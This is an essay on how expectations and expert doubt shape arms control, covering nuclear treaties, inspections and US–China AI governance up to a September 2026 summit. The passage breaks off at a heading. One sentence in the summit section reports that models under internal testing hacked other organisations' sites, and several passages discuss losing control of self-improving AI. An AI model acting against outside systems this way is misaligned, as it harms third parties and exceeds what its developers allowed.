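The ozone treaty is weaker evidence about expectations than it first appears. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, even if the United States acted alone. The United States was the largest consumer of these chemicals, and cutting them was its best choice whatever it expected other countries to do. The trade measures and the clause mattered most for countries with less to gain. The Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to gases that warm the climate, also has a trade measure that applies only after enough countries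 have joined. Barrett and his co-authors note that the amendment won strong support from both parties in the US Senate.

### Courts, the laws of war and communities of experts

Law can coordinate states even when nobody enforces it. Governments often obey the International Court of Justice, although it has no police. In *Adjudicating in Anarchy* (2004), Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams argued that this is because many territorial disputes resemble Myerson's example of two people claiming the same object. A ruling makes one side's claim a focal point, so the loser expects the winner to stand firm and gives way. Libya and Chad, for example, had fought over the Aouzou Strip. The court awarded it to Chad in 1994, and Libya withdrew its troops within months.

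By this theory, a court ruling should work best in border disputes, and poorly where a state would rather fight than lose. Rulings also help because the court gives a single answer. AI experts disagree in public, and a government can find one to support almost any expectation, so one expert's doubts are less likely to become a focal point than a court ruling is.

James Morrow has applied similar reasoning to the laws of war, in a 2007 article and in *Order within Anarchy* (2014). Two armies may each be willing to spare prisoners if the other does, but they need to know what counts as a violation and whether the enemy accepts the rule. A treaty gives both sides the same definition, and ratification shows each that the other has publicly accepted it. In his data on twentieth-century wars, each side tended to match the other's compliance or violations, and the link was stronger when both had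 ratified the relevant treaty. One would expect this pattern in a game with two equilibria, and it means that shared law can make retaliation quicker as well as restraint safer.

States choose which treaties to ratify, so those that ratify a treaty may be the ones that would have behaved well without it. In the Second World War, Germany treated British and American prisoners far better than Soviet ones. Nazi racial policy explains much more of that difference than the Soviet Union's failure to ratify the 1929 convention on prisoners of war.

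Experts can also create the expectations that an agreement depends on. Emanuel Adler's *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992) traces how American scientists and strategists, including Schelling, developed the idea of nuclear arms control in the late 1950s and 1960s. They argued, for example, that missile defences could make both sides less safe by encouraging each to build more missiles. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so these ideas couldn't come from experience. The ideas reached American officials through government posts and Soviet scientists through meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. When US defence secretary Robert McNamara put the argument to Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin found it strange that anyone should object to defence. Five years later the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences.

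The history Adler describes is the closest precedent for experts making cooperation more likely by changing what each side expects the other to understand. That process took over a decade, and the experts had a worked-out proposal and personal access to both governments, neither of which an expert who voices a doubt in an interview has. A competing explanation of the case, discussed below, involves satellites.

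### Whether others follow a state that leaves

The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, left in November 2020 and rejoined in February 2021. No other country left in those years, and Nicaragua and Syria joined after the announcement. If expectations are as important as the assurance game suggests, the departure of a leading member should have led others to leave.

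The Paris Agreement is easy to stay in because each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A government that had lost faith in the others could do less without leaving, so counting withdrawals misses most of the harm that pessimism could have caused. A second American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and its influence on other countries' efforts will take years to appear.

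The Kyoto Protocol, whose targets were binding, fared worse. The United States refused to ratify it in 2001. Canada withdrew in 2011, and its environment minister said that the protocol couldn't work without the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets. Yet Canada's emissions were also far above its target, and withdrawing spared it the expense of making up the difference. Like the carbon tax surveys, the two cases suggest that partners' absence matters more when an agreement demands a real sacrifice, but the treaties also differed in other ways that could explain the outcomes.

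### Restraint without a treaty after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, is a harder test because each side's security depends on what the other does. According to Good Authority, it allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 launchers in all and 1,550 deployed warheads. The treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026.

Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to the main limits for another year. Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that his government never formally replied. Six days after the treaty lapsed, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He paired this conditional commitment with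 a reassuring public forecast, saying he had reason to think Washington was in no hurry to abandon the limits.

Many experts expected worse, and four of them discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* whether the lapse could set off an arms race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimated in May that Russia could in theory add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles. The United States could move quickly too. The Nautilus Institute's *After New START* explains that a 2024 law allows the air force to raise the number of nuclear-capable B-52 bombers from 46 to 76 once the treaty is no longer in force.

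By late November neither side had openly gone past the old limits. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that the United States had claimed the freedom to act as it chose, but he said it was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads, according to *Гатилов*, Mamrov's (2026) article for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) still puts both countries below 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but his figures, 659 for the United States and 540 for Russia, are the last that the two exchanged, in September 2022. Analysts can use satellite images to count missiles in silos and bombers on runways, but not the warheads on each missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, while the treaty still applied.

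Nine months of public pessimism have not produced a visible arms race. Each side may be holding back because it expects the other to, as Lavrov said. Or neither may have had much reason or time to do anything else, since new missiles take years to build and money is short. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until one side starts a buildup.

The arguments in Washington against keeping the limits were mostly about payoffs. Charles Richard, a former head of US Strategic Command, testified that a one-year extension would stop the United States from responding to China's build-up and, without inspections, would increase uncertainty. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, testified in reply that the country would be worse off facing China while Russia was rapidly adding warheads, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary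 of state for arms control, objected that the treaty left out Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons. In September Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was preparing to promote its own tactical weapons. None of these objections depends on predicting that Russia would cheat on the old limits.

Bargaining over terms is another, simpler reason why no new treaty has followed. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* recalls Schelling's point that each party weighs the shared benefits of a deal against its wish for the best possible terms. A government can hold out for more even when it fully expects the other side to keep its word. Trump said he wanted a better treaty that would last. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the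 enemy of the good", 2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in further initiatives. By the end of September, the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

### What inspectors might see

Arms control may be rare for a reason that has little to do with expectations. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom agree to inspections because inspectors can learn too much. A visit that shows a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. The paper finds the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because good enough inspections would let a state prove its compliance without others having to trust it.

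Monitoring must therefore be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, there is no deal. In the easiest cases, spies and satellites provide enough monitoring, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which has no inspections.

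Invented numbers can illustrate their conditions. Two states share benefits worth 1 a year, or 10 in all, since they value each year at 90 per cent of the one before. Fighting now would leave the first state with 6 and the second with 3, and destroy the rest. If the second state managed to arm in secret, it could get 7. Each year of trying reduces its payoff by 0.1 and has a 20 per cent chance of success. A deal then deters it from cheating only if monitoring has at least a 61 per cent chance a year of catching an attempt, or somewhat more if inspections also weaken it in a war. But if what the inspectors learn raises the first state's payoff from fighting above about 6.3, no division of the benefits satisfies both sides, because either the first state would rather fight or the second would rather expel the inspectors and arm. If inspections reliable enough to deter cheating would raise that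 payoff to 6.5, the two states can't make a deal, even though fighting would destroy a tenth of the benefits.

Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries:

- **Iraq after 1991.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran both his concealment efforts and his bodyguard. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of letting inspectors in.
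- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited battleships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have needed inspections. The British Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **The Cold War.** A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks led to an agreement in 1972, after satellites had improved. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that they couldn't accept such visits themselves. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower inspections, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing details of the others.

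The community of experts Adler describes already existed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman's comparison of the 1964 and 1972 talks therefore suggests that the community's ideas weren't enough before satellites could check compliance, but it doesn't show that satellites would have been enough without those ideas.

A false belief can reinforce itself without coming true, as happened with Iraq. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as proof that it had weapons to hide. They worked to overthrow Saddam Hussein, which gave him more reason to obstruct. Their suspicion helped to bring about a war, but the weapons did not exist, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

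Coe and Vaynman's explanation is strong because officials gave the reasons it predicts in their own papers, many of them secret at the time. Coe and Vaynman also show in an online appendix that their model's main results hold when both sides can arm, which brings the model closer to a race. But their explanation leaves more room for expectations than they suggest. The trade-off between transparency and security determines which deals are possible, and they assume that states make a deal whenever a workable one exists. Their model also has an equilibrium with no deal, in which one state arms and shuts out monitors, and the other responds. They use this equilibrium as the punishment for cheating, but two governments that both expected talks to fail could remain in it even when a deal was available.

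Doubt can be an obstacle to arms control, but according to the New Books Network, Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as a change of leader, can also make it possible.

This distinction affects which expert doubts apply to a proposed treaty. Lewis suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. This would be a closed deal, because all three are already under that number, with China at roughly 492, and satellites can count the weapons. A warning that inspectors would miss cheating therefore does not apply to it. For AI, the problem is more like that of interwar aircraft factories. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that technology with both civilian and military uses is hardest to control when the two uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is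 spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. An expert who doubts an AI treaty on those grounds may be describing an obstacle that would exist even if nobody mentioned it.

### Why doubt and failure go together

Experts tend to doubt treaties that face real obstacles, so the treaties they doubt would fail more often than others even if governments ignored the experts. In a hypothetical set of 200 proposed treaties, half face serious obstacles. Whatever anyone says, 70 per cent of the hard ones and 20 per cent of the easy ones fail. Experts voice doubts about 80 per cent of the hard ones and 20 per cent of the easy ones. Of the 100 treaties they doubt, 60 fail, compared with 30 of the other 100.

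| | Experts doubt it | Experts don't doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard treaties that fail | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Easy treaties that fail | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| All treaties that fail | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

Doubted treaties fail twice as often as others, although the doubts don't cause the failures. Comparing hard treaties only with other hard ones removes the difference, but researchers can't measure a treaty's obstacles perfectly. If they misclassified a quarter of the hard treaties and a quarter of the easier ones, doubted treaties would still fail about 25 percentage points more often than the others in each group. Researchers could easily mistake that gap for an effect of doubt.

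Low expectations can also be a result of talks going badly, because officials who know about the trouble lower expectations in advance. Before Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, officials said there was little hope of a major deal, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). The three leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable and no arms control talks. China had consistently refused three-way arms reductions, arguing that its arsenal was much smaller, as the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. That refusal explains both the low hopes and the modest result.

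The most sweeping sceptics make an argument of the same form. In *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray held that states hostile enough to need arms control are too hostile to achieve it. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, still cites him, and in August 2026 it mocked commentators who write as if hostile opponents were willing to limit the weapons they need (NIPP 2026). If Gray was right, his doubts explained why arms control fails and did not cause it to fail. His book did not prevent New START, which suggests that governments can ignore one prominent sceptic for decades. But that example can't show whether the constant presence of such sceptics keeps governments from trying to negotiate other treaties.

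The opposite error is to overlook warnings that worked. If Kennedy's forecast helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons, it would look in the record like a bad prediction that had no effect. Studies that count only doubts followed by failure would leave it out.

Better evidence would come from doubts that arose for reasons unrelated to a treaty's prospects, such as a forged document or an analyst's arithmetic error that became public during negotiations. Historians could then look for officials who changed their advice after hearing the doubt and said why. The archives that Coe and Vaynman use show that officials sometimes wrote down such reasoning. British ministers, for example, recorded in 1933 that inspections would expose the "nakedness of the land". Nobody has yet found a comparable record of a government abandoning a workable arms treaty because an outside expert had predicted its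 failure.

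## The claim that talk of an AI race produces the race

Some writers think that false forecasts are already making an international agreement on AI less likely. They argue that Americans who describe AI as a race with China help to start that race, and that people who call an agreement hopeless discourage governments from seeking one. Their critics reply that the pessimists are only describing obstacles that would exist whatever anyone said.

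The race story concerns what the rival wants, whereas doubts about verification concern what inspectors could check. Suppose an American official sees a 30 per cent chance that China is determined to reach AGI first and would break any agreement, and a 90 per cent chance that it would comply if it is not. The chance of compliance is then 63 per cent, above the 57 per cent threshold in the earlier example. If the race story raises the official's estimate that China is determined to win from 30 to 50 per cent, the chance of compliance falls to 45 per cent and the official will favour racing. Good evidence about Chinese plans could reverse that change. It would do less to reassure an official who thinks that China has no such plan today but that nobody could tell if it adopted one.

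### From a warning to a "dangerous fiction"

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early version of the argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways of describing AI development that might encourage cooperation. But they thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had just announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI.

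Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argued that the story of a US–China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win", he wrote, and the strong versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. He added that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. In his view, the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States.

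If he is right, the race story starts from a false belief, as Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies do. In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, that its leaders have not made AGI a national target, and that there is no sign of a huge state project to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through industry. The latest Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not tried to pool the country's computing power.

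This evidence is good but has limits. Public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. China may also be holding back because it lacks advanced chips, in which case it could start racing once it had them. A government that isn't racing to AGI might still reject limits on AI. For example, one that wants AI in every factory could object to a cap on computing power.

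### What officials in Washington heard

In Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, talk of an AI race first influences American officials, who hear that China is racing, come to believe it, and decide to speed up American development and keep China behind.

Plenty of evidence supports the first step. In 2021 a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned about China's progress and called for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration introduced broad controls in October 2022. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced these controls to a few officials, some of whom had worked together at a Georgetown University think tank or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also served on the commission. In 2024 another official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme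 like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues note.

It is harder to show that officials believed what they heard. Transformer repeats a report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But Axios reporters who spoke privately to Joe Biden's senior staff in January 2025 found them preoccupied with keeping China from winning. Even so, the administration may have had reasons for the export controls besides fear of an AGI race. Pew Research Center notes that Biden also wanted to stop adversaries from using American AI for cyberattacks or military purposes, which would be a reason for controls even without a race.

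The race story also doesn't determine which policy an official will choose. Biden's advisers used it to justify restricting chip sales to China. But Nvidia, which makes the chips, argues that America "wins" by selling its technology to the world, and David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, has argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips. Rendall and colleagues see the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently raced either.

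Some officials cite the race to justify decisions they would have made anyway. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks then said that R1 showed the president had been right. His argument may have helped defend the decision, but it came too late to cause it. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it. If so, some politicians may use the argument without believing it, and a more accurate picture of China wouldn't change their votes.

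Lobbyists have used the idea of an AI race to argue against regulation. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same language in both parties. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down".

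*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses what people said at the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. It finds that "AI nationalism", which tied the technology to American business, innovation and democracy, left little room for criticism. This is evidence about which arguments people made, but not about whether any senator would have voted differently without them.

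Experiments that vary the message could help fill that gap, but there are few. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early survey experiment on how to warn people about a US–China arms race, and concludes that such warnings have to explain the trade-offs between policies. In a 2025 pilot study, *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people considered a scenario in which AI led to a national conflict. Their average estimate of the chance that the United States and China would ever agree to a robust pause rose from 13 to 19 per cent. The study is too small to settle anything, but if all talk of conflict made cooperation seem less likely, the estimate should have fallen. A vivid story about where a race leads may affect expectations differently from a claim that the rival is determined to win it.

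### What China has heard

The prophecy would fulfil itself only if Chinese leaders also heard the American story, concluded that the United States wants to dominate them, and started racing in response. Rendall and colleagues say only that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold.

The most direct evidence is a remark Samm Sacks heard at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as Trump's AI Action Plan came out. The plan opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it identifies both the American statement and the Chinese debate it affected. A paper published by Tsinghua University also says that the race narrative deepens the distrust between the two countries.

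However, Chinese suspicion is partly a response to what the United States has done, not just to what Americans have said. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. The column attributes this fear to the blacklists and export controls that Washington has justified on national security grounds. If race talk helped produce those controls, it is still an indirect cause of the suspicion, but Americans couldn't remove the suspicion just by changing how they talk.

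Nobody has yet documented a Chinese decision to race because of American rhetoric, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's own evidence so far counts against the claim that the rhetoric has had this effect. Americans have been warning of a race since 2017, but eight years later he and Loke still found no Chinese race to AGI. The warnings may have helped to speed up American AI development without having the same effect in China.

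### Whether anyone has tried

Pessimism could also prevent an agreement by stopping people from proposing one. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Katja Grace (2026) questions the common belief that coordinating to avoid building more dangerous AI is incredibly hard. She points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all run leading AI companies and say that AI poses a huge risk. She asks whether a pause would really not happen if they agreed among themselves that they wanted one. She also asks whether China's leader is beyond incentives, or whether the Americans have nothing he wants.

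In Grace's account, the company heads hear that coordination is hopeless, believe it, and don't try. She gives no evidence that this belief is the reason they don't try. They may instead want to win, or fear that investors would leave a company that stopped. But her questions reveal a weakness in the common view, since many people who call coordination impossible never say which step would fail.

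A related argument is that it is too early to say "China will never agree" when nobody has offered China any terms. Negotiators usually discover what the other side will accept by making proposals and trading concessions, possibly on unrelated matters, and a government that rejects one draft may accept another. With the earlier payoffs, an agreement that held would be worth 6 more to each side than a mutual race, so even a 5 per cent chance of getting one would justify talks that lowered each side's payoff by less than 0.3.

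This argument is strong against a prediction, made without reasons, that a government will refuse, but weaker against one that gives reasons. A government's answers to similar proposals are evidence, and China has refused three-way nuclear cuts. On the other side, MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements about AI risk and cooperation, and notes that the Chinese scientist Yi Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. But MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to superintelligence, was looking for hopeful signs, and Yi Zeng's signature doesn't commit the Chinese government.

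### The case that doubt only reports obstacles

Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that many advocates are wrong to see an AI treaty as a coordination problem. American companies build most of the leading models, and the United States controls much of the supply of chips. If American voters wanted limits on AI, their government could pass them on its own. The United States therefore wants very little from other countries on AI and has no reason to make concessions. On this view, it would reject a treaty even if it were certain that China would comply, so an expert's doubts about China would make no difference.

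Leicht describes two more obstacles. Verification would require each power to let outsiders see secrets about its models and how it trains them. Researchers have made progress on the technology for this, but not on making it acceptable to suspicious governments. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as a technical law on a minor issue and almost failed when AI became important enough for heads of government to reopen earlier compromises.

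Leicht's argument about American incentives works best for dangers that the United States can control by itself. It is weaker for the danger that a Chinese laboratory loses control of a superintelligent system, because no American law could prevent that. A government that took this danger seriously would want something from China after all. His conclusion therefore depends partly on how worried American leaders are, which experts can change.

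*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the London institute Chatham House, similarly concludes that the politics and economics of AI make international coordination close to impossible, and that rapid progress may have to wait for a crisis, such as an AI-driven financial collapse or a loss of control. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks. In the terms used earlier, a crisis lowers the payoff from having no agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that crises don't reliably produce good rules, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19. They want governments to prepare draft treaties and private channels of communication in advance.

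Some of the barriers they describe are themselves beliefs. They say that rivals can't trust each other to keep military limits and that countries disagree about basic facts. They also describe AGI or superintelligence as the key goal of the competition between the United States and China. Ó hÉigeartaigh would say that this repeats the fiction, and that one of their obstacles would shrink if American experts stopped describing the competition that way. Their point about secrecy doesn't depend on the race story, because China would have reason to keep outsiders away from its models even if neither country was racing.

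Leicht, too, expects narrow agreements to follow alarming events, and what happened in the spring of 2026 partly supports him. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. In May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggested that Mythos was a very important reason AI safety had returned to the public agenda between the United States and China, for the first time since their talks in Geneva in May 2024. But no disaster had occurred, so evidence of what a model could do was apparently enough to restart the discussion, even though experts had been calling cooperation unlikely for years.

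The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives a historical reason for doubt. China distrusts arms control partly because it never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until after that crisis. The claim about the negotiators is overstated, because the United States and the Soviet Union had already signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and allowed inspections. The same article notes that in 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make, but it shows that China doesn't reject every agreement about AI.

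The pessimists' advice could also make their forecast more likely to come true. Leicht wants researchers to work mostly on responses to crises rather than on treaties to prevent them. If researchers and their funders follow this advice, fewer people will develop preventive treaties, and governments will have fewer workable proposals. This effect is as speculative as Grace's, since nobody has shown that funders have changed their plans for this reason. It could also be harmless, because governments could use a treaty drafted for a crisis before one happens.

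### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warned that AI systems might become able to design their own successors, which could increase the risk of losing control of them. The company said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, but it had doubts about whether a pause could work. It expected to join a pause if others could verify it and if other developers at or near the frontier also joined.

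This is the preference of a player in an assurance game. Anthropic saw little point in pausing alone, because that would only change who was in front. It also warned that developers can hide the training of a model far more easily than a state can hide missile silos, and that the incentive to cheat is "enormous". These are doubts about what anyone could check, and Anthropic responded by promising research on verification.

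Gordon Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that the word "China" never appears in the company's analysis. He adds that "China is unlikely to play ball". He thinks China's interest in safeguards is mostly an attempt to blunt the American lead, but cites no evidence for this. Better inspections would help to answer Anthropic's doubts, but not Goldstein's unless China agreed to them.

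The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, argues that better verification would not be enough. Its members once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it. They also say that nobody could force a large state to stop cheating, even if inspectors caught it. But in Gan's model, the threat that others would resume development can be enough to deter cheating. The group also argues that Anthropic's warnings reinforce an American tendency to see AI as a weapon against China. Its members therefore think talk of danger can affect policy, although they would expect a pause to fail in any case.

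The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China but not signing any agreements. It cites the Soviet Union, which began a huge secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the 1972 convention banning such weapons. That convention had no inspections, so the example is a strong argument against an AI treaty without inspections but a weaker one against a treaty that includes them.

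Chinese analysts were also sceptical. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai responded within two weeks with *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They noted that Anthropic had filed to go public three days before its statement and released a powerful new model five days after it. They also cited a report that the company had sent six engineers to help the US National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. They concluded that no state was inclined to restrict itself voluntarily, and that the proposal could become a rhetorical tool in the competition between states. Most of these objections concern Anthropic's conduct, and the researchers could have raised them even if no American had ever spoken of a race.

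To explain why a pause would be hard to verify, the Fudan researchers cited Anthropic's own admission that AI is a harder problem than nuclear arms control. Chinese analysts thus used an American expert opinion about verification as evidence against an agreement. They also gave other reasons for thinking verification difficult, so they might well have reached the same conclusion without Anthropic's statement, and there is no sign that their article changed a decision in Beijing.

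## Doubts and results at the US–China summit of September 2026

In the ten days before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, analysts published doubts about an AI agreement between the United States and China. Both governments then published what they had agreed. The forecasts, talks and results are all dated, so readers can check whether the doubts came early enough to affect the outcome.

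### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. A few days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Some observers were doubtful even then. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, called the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* said a new trade board seemed designed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that the two countries would manage tensions without resolving their main conflicts. But a commentary from Fudan University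 (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

By late July the AI talks were on the agenda for Xi's visit. Asia Times (2026) reported that the main topics would be the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property. Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead.

Fear of losing control of AI grew over the summer. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress. Both companies paused training and then largely resumed it. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. Sam Altman of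 OpenAI slowed his company's work, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

Amodei wanted cooperation with China on slowing down, but he also wanted to keep the American restrictions on China's purchases of advanced chips. On 14 September China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Trump said that "very negative forces" had exaggerated the danger.

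### What the analysts doubted

The commentary ranged from cautious to dismissive. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), adding in the same headline that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported analysts' warnings about where the race might lead. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, quoted Samm Sacks, the China specialist who had described the use of the word "China" in Washington. Fellows of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), another Washington think tank, made the bleakest forecasts in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026). Wagman's commentary for Fortune, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026),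 proposed a way around the distrust.

| Source | Date | Grounds | Forecast or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | 14 September | Concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda | Don't count on a slowdown, but don't rule one out |
| Wagman | 15 September | Distrust and verification | Neither side will hold back unless it is confident that the other is constrained |
| Analysts in CBS News | 16 September | Distrust | The race could drive humanity "off a cliff" |
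| Samm Sacks in ABC News | 17 September | Distrust and competing interests, in the report's account | A formal agreement is "near impossible", but the leaders don't need one |
| Kevin Allison of CEPA | 21 September | Interests: the two sides define risk differently | "At best", a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks |
| Elly Rostoum of CEPA | 21 September | Interests: neither side has much appetite | No real collaboration |
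| James Lewis of CEPA | 21 September | Interests: each side wants concessions at little cost | No big breakthroughs |

Only some of these analysts' doubts were about China cheating. Allison thought that Beijing cared most about protecting the Communist Party, so better inspections would not have resolved his doubt. Rostoum raised the question of compliance, recalling that the two countries had agreed in the mid-2010s to stop hacking each other and that little remained of the deal.

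Another CEPA fellow, Emily Otto, disagreed with her colleagues' emphasis. She argued that either country would try frantically to stop an AI that was improving itself out of control, so both had an interest in preventing one. She wanted the United States to go first by forbidding its companies to fully automate their research. This would be a costly signal of the kind Kydd described, but a rival that wanted to win the race might take advantage of it.

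### A pact without trust

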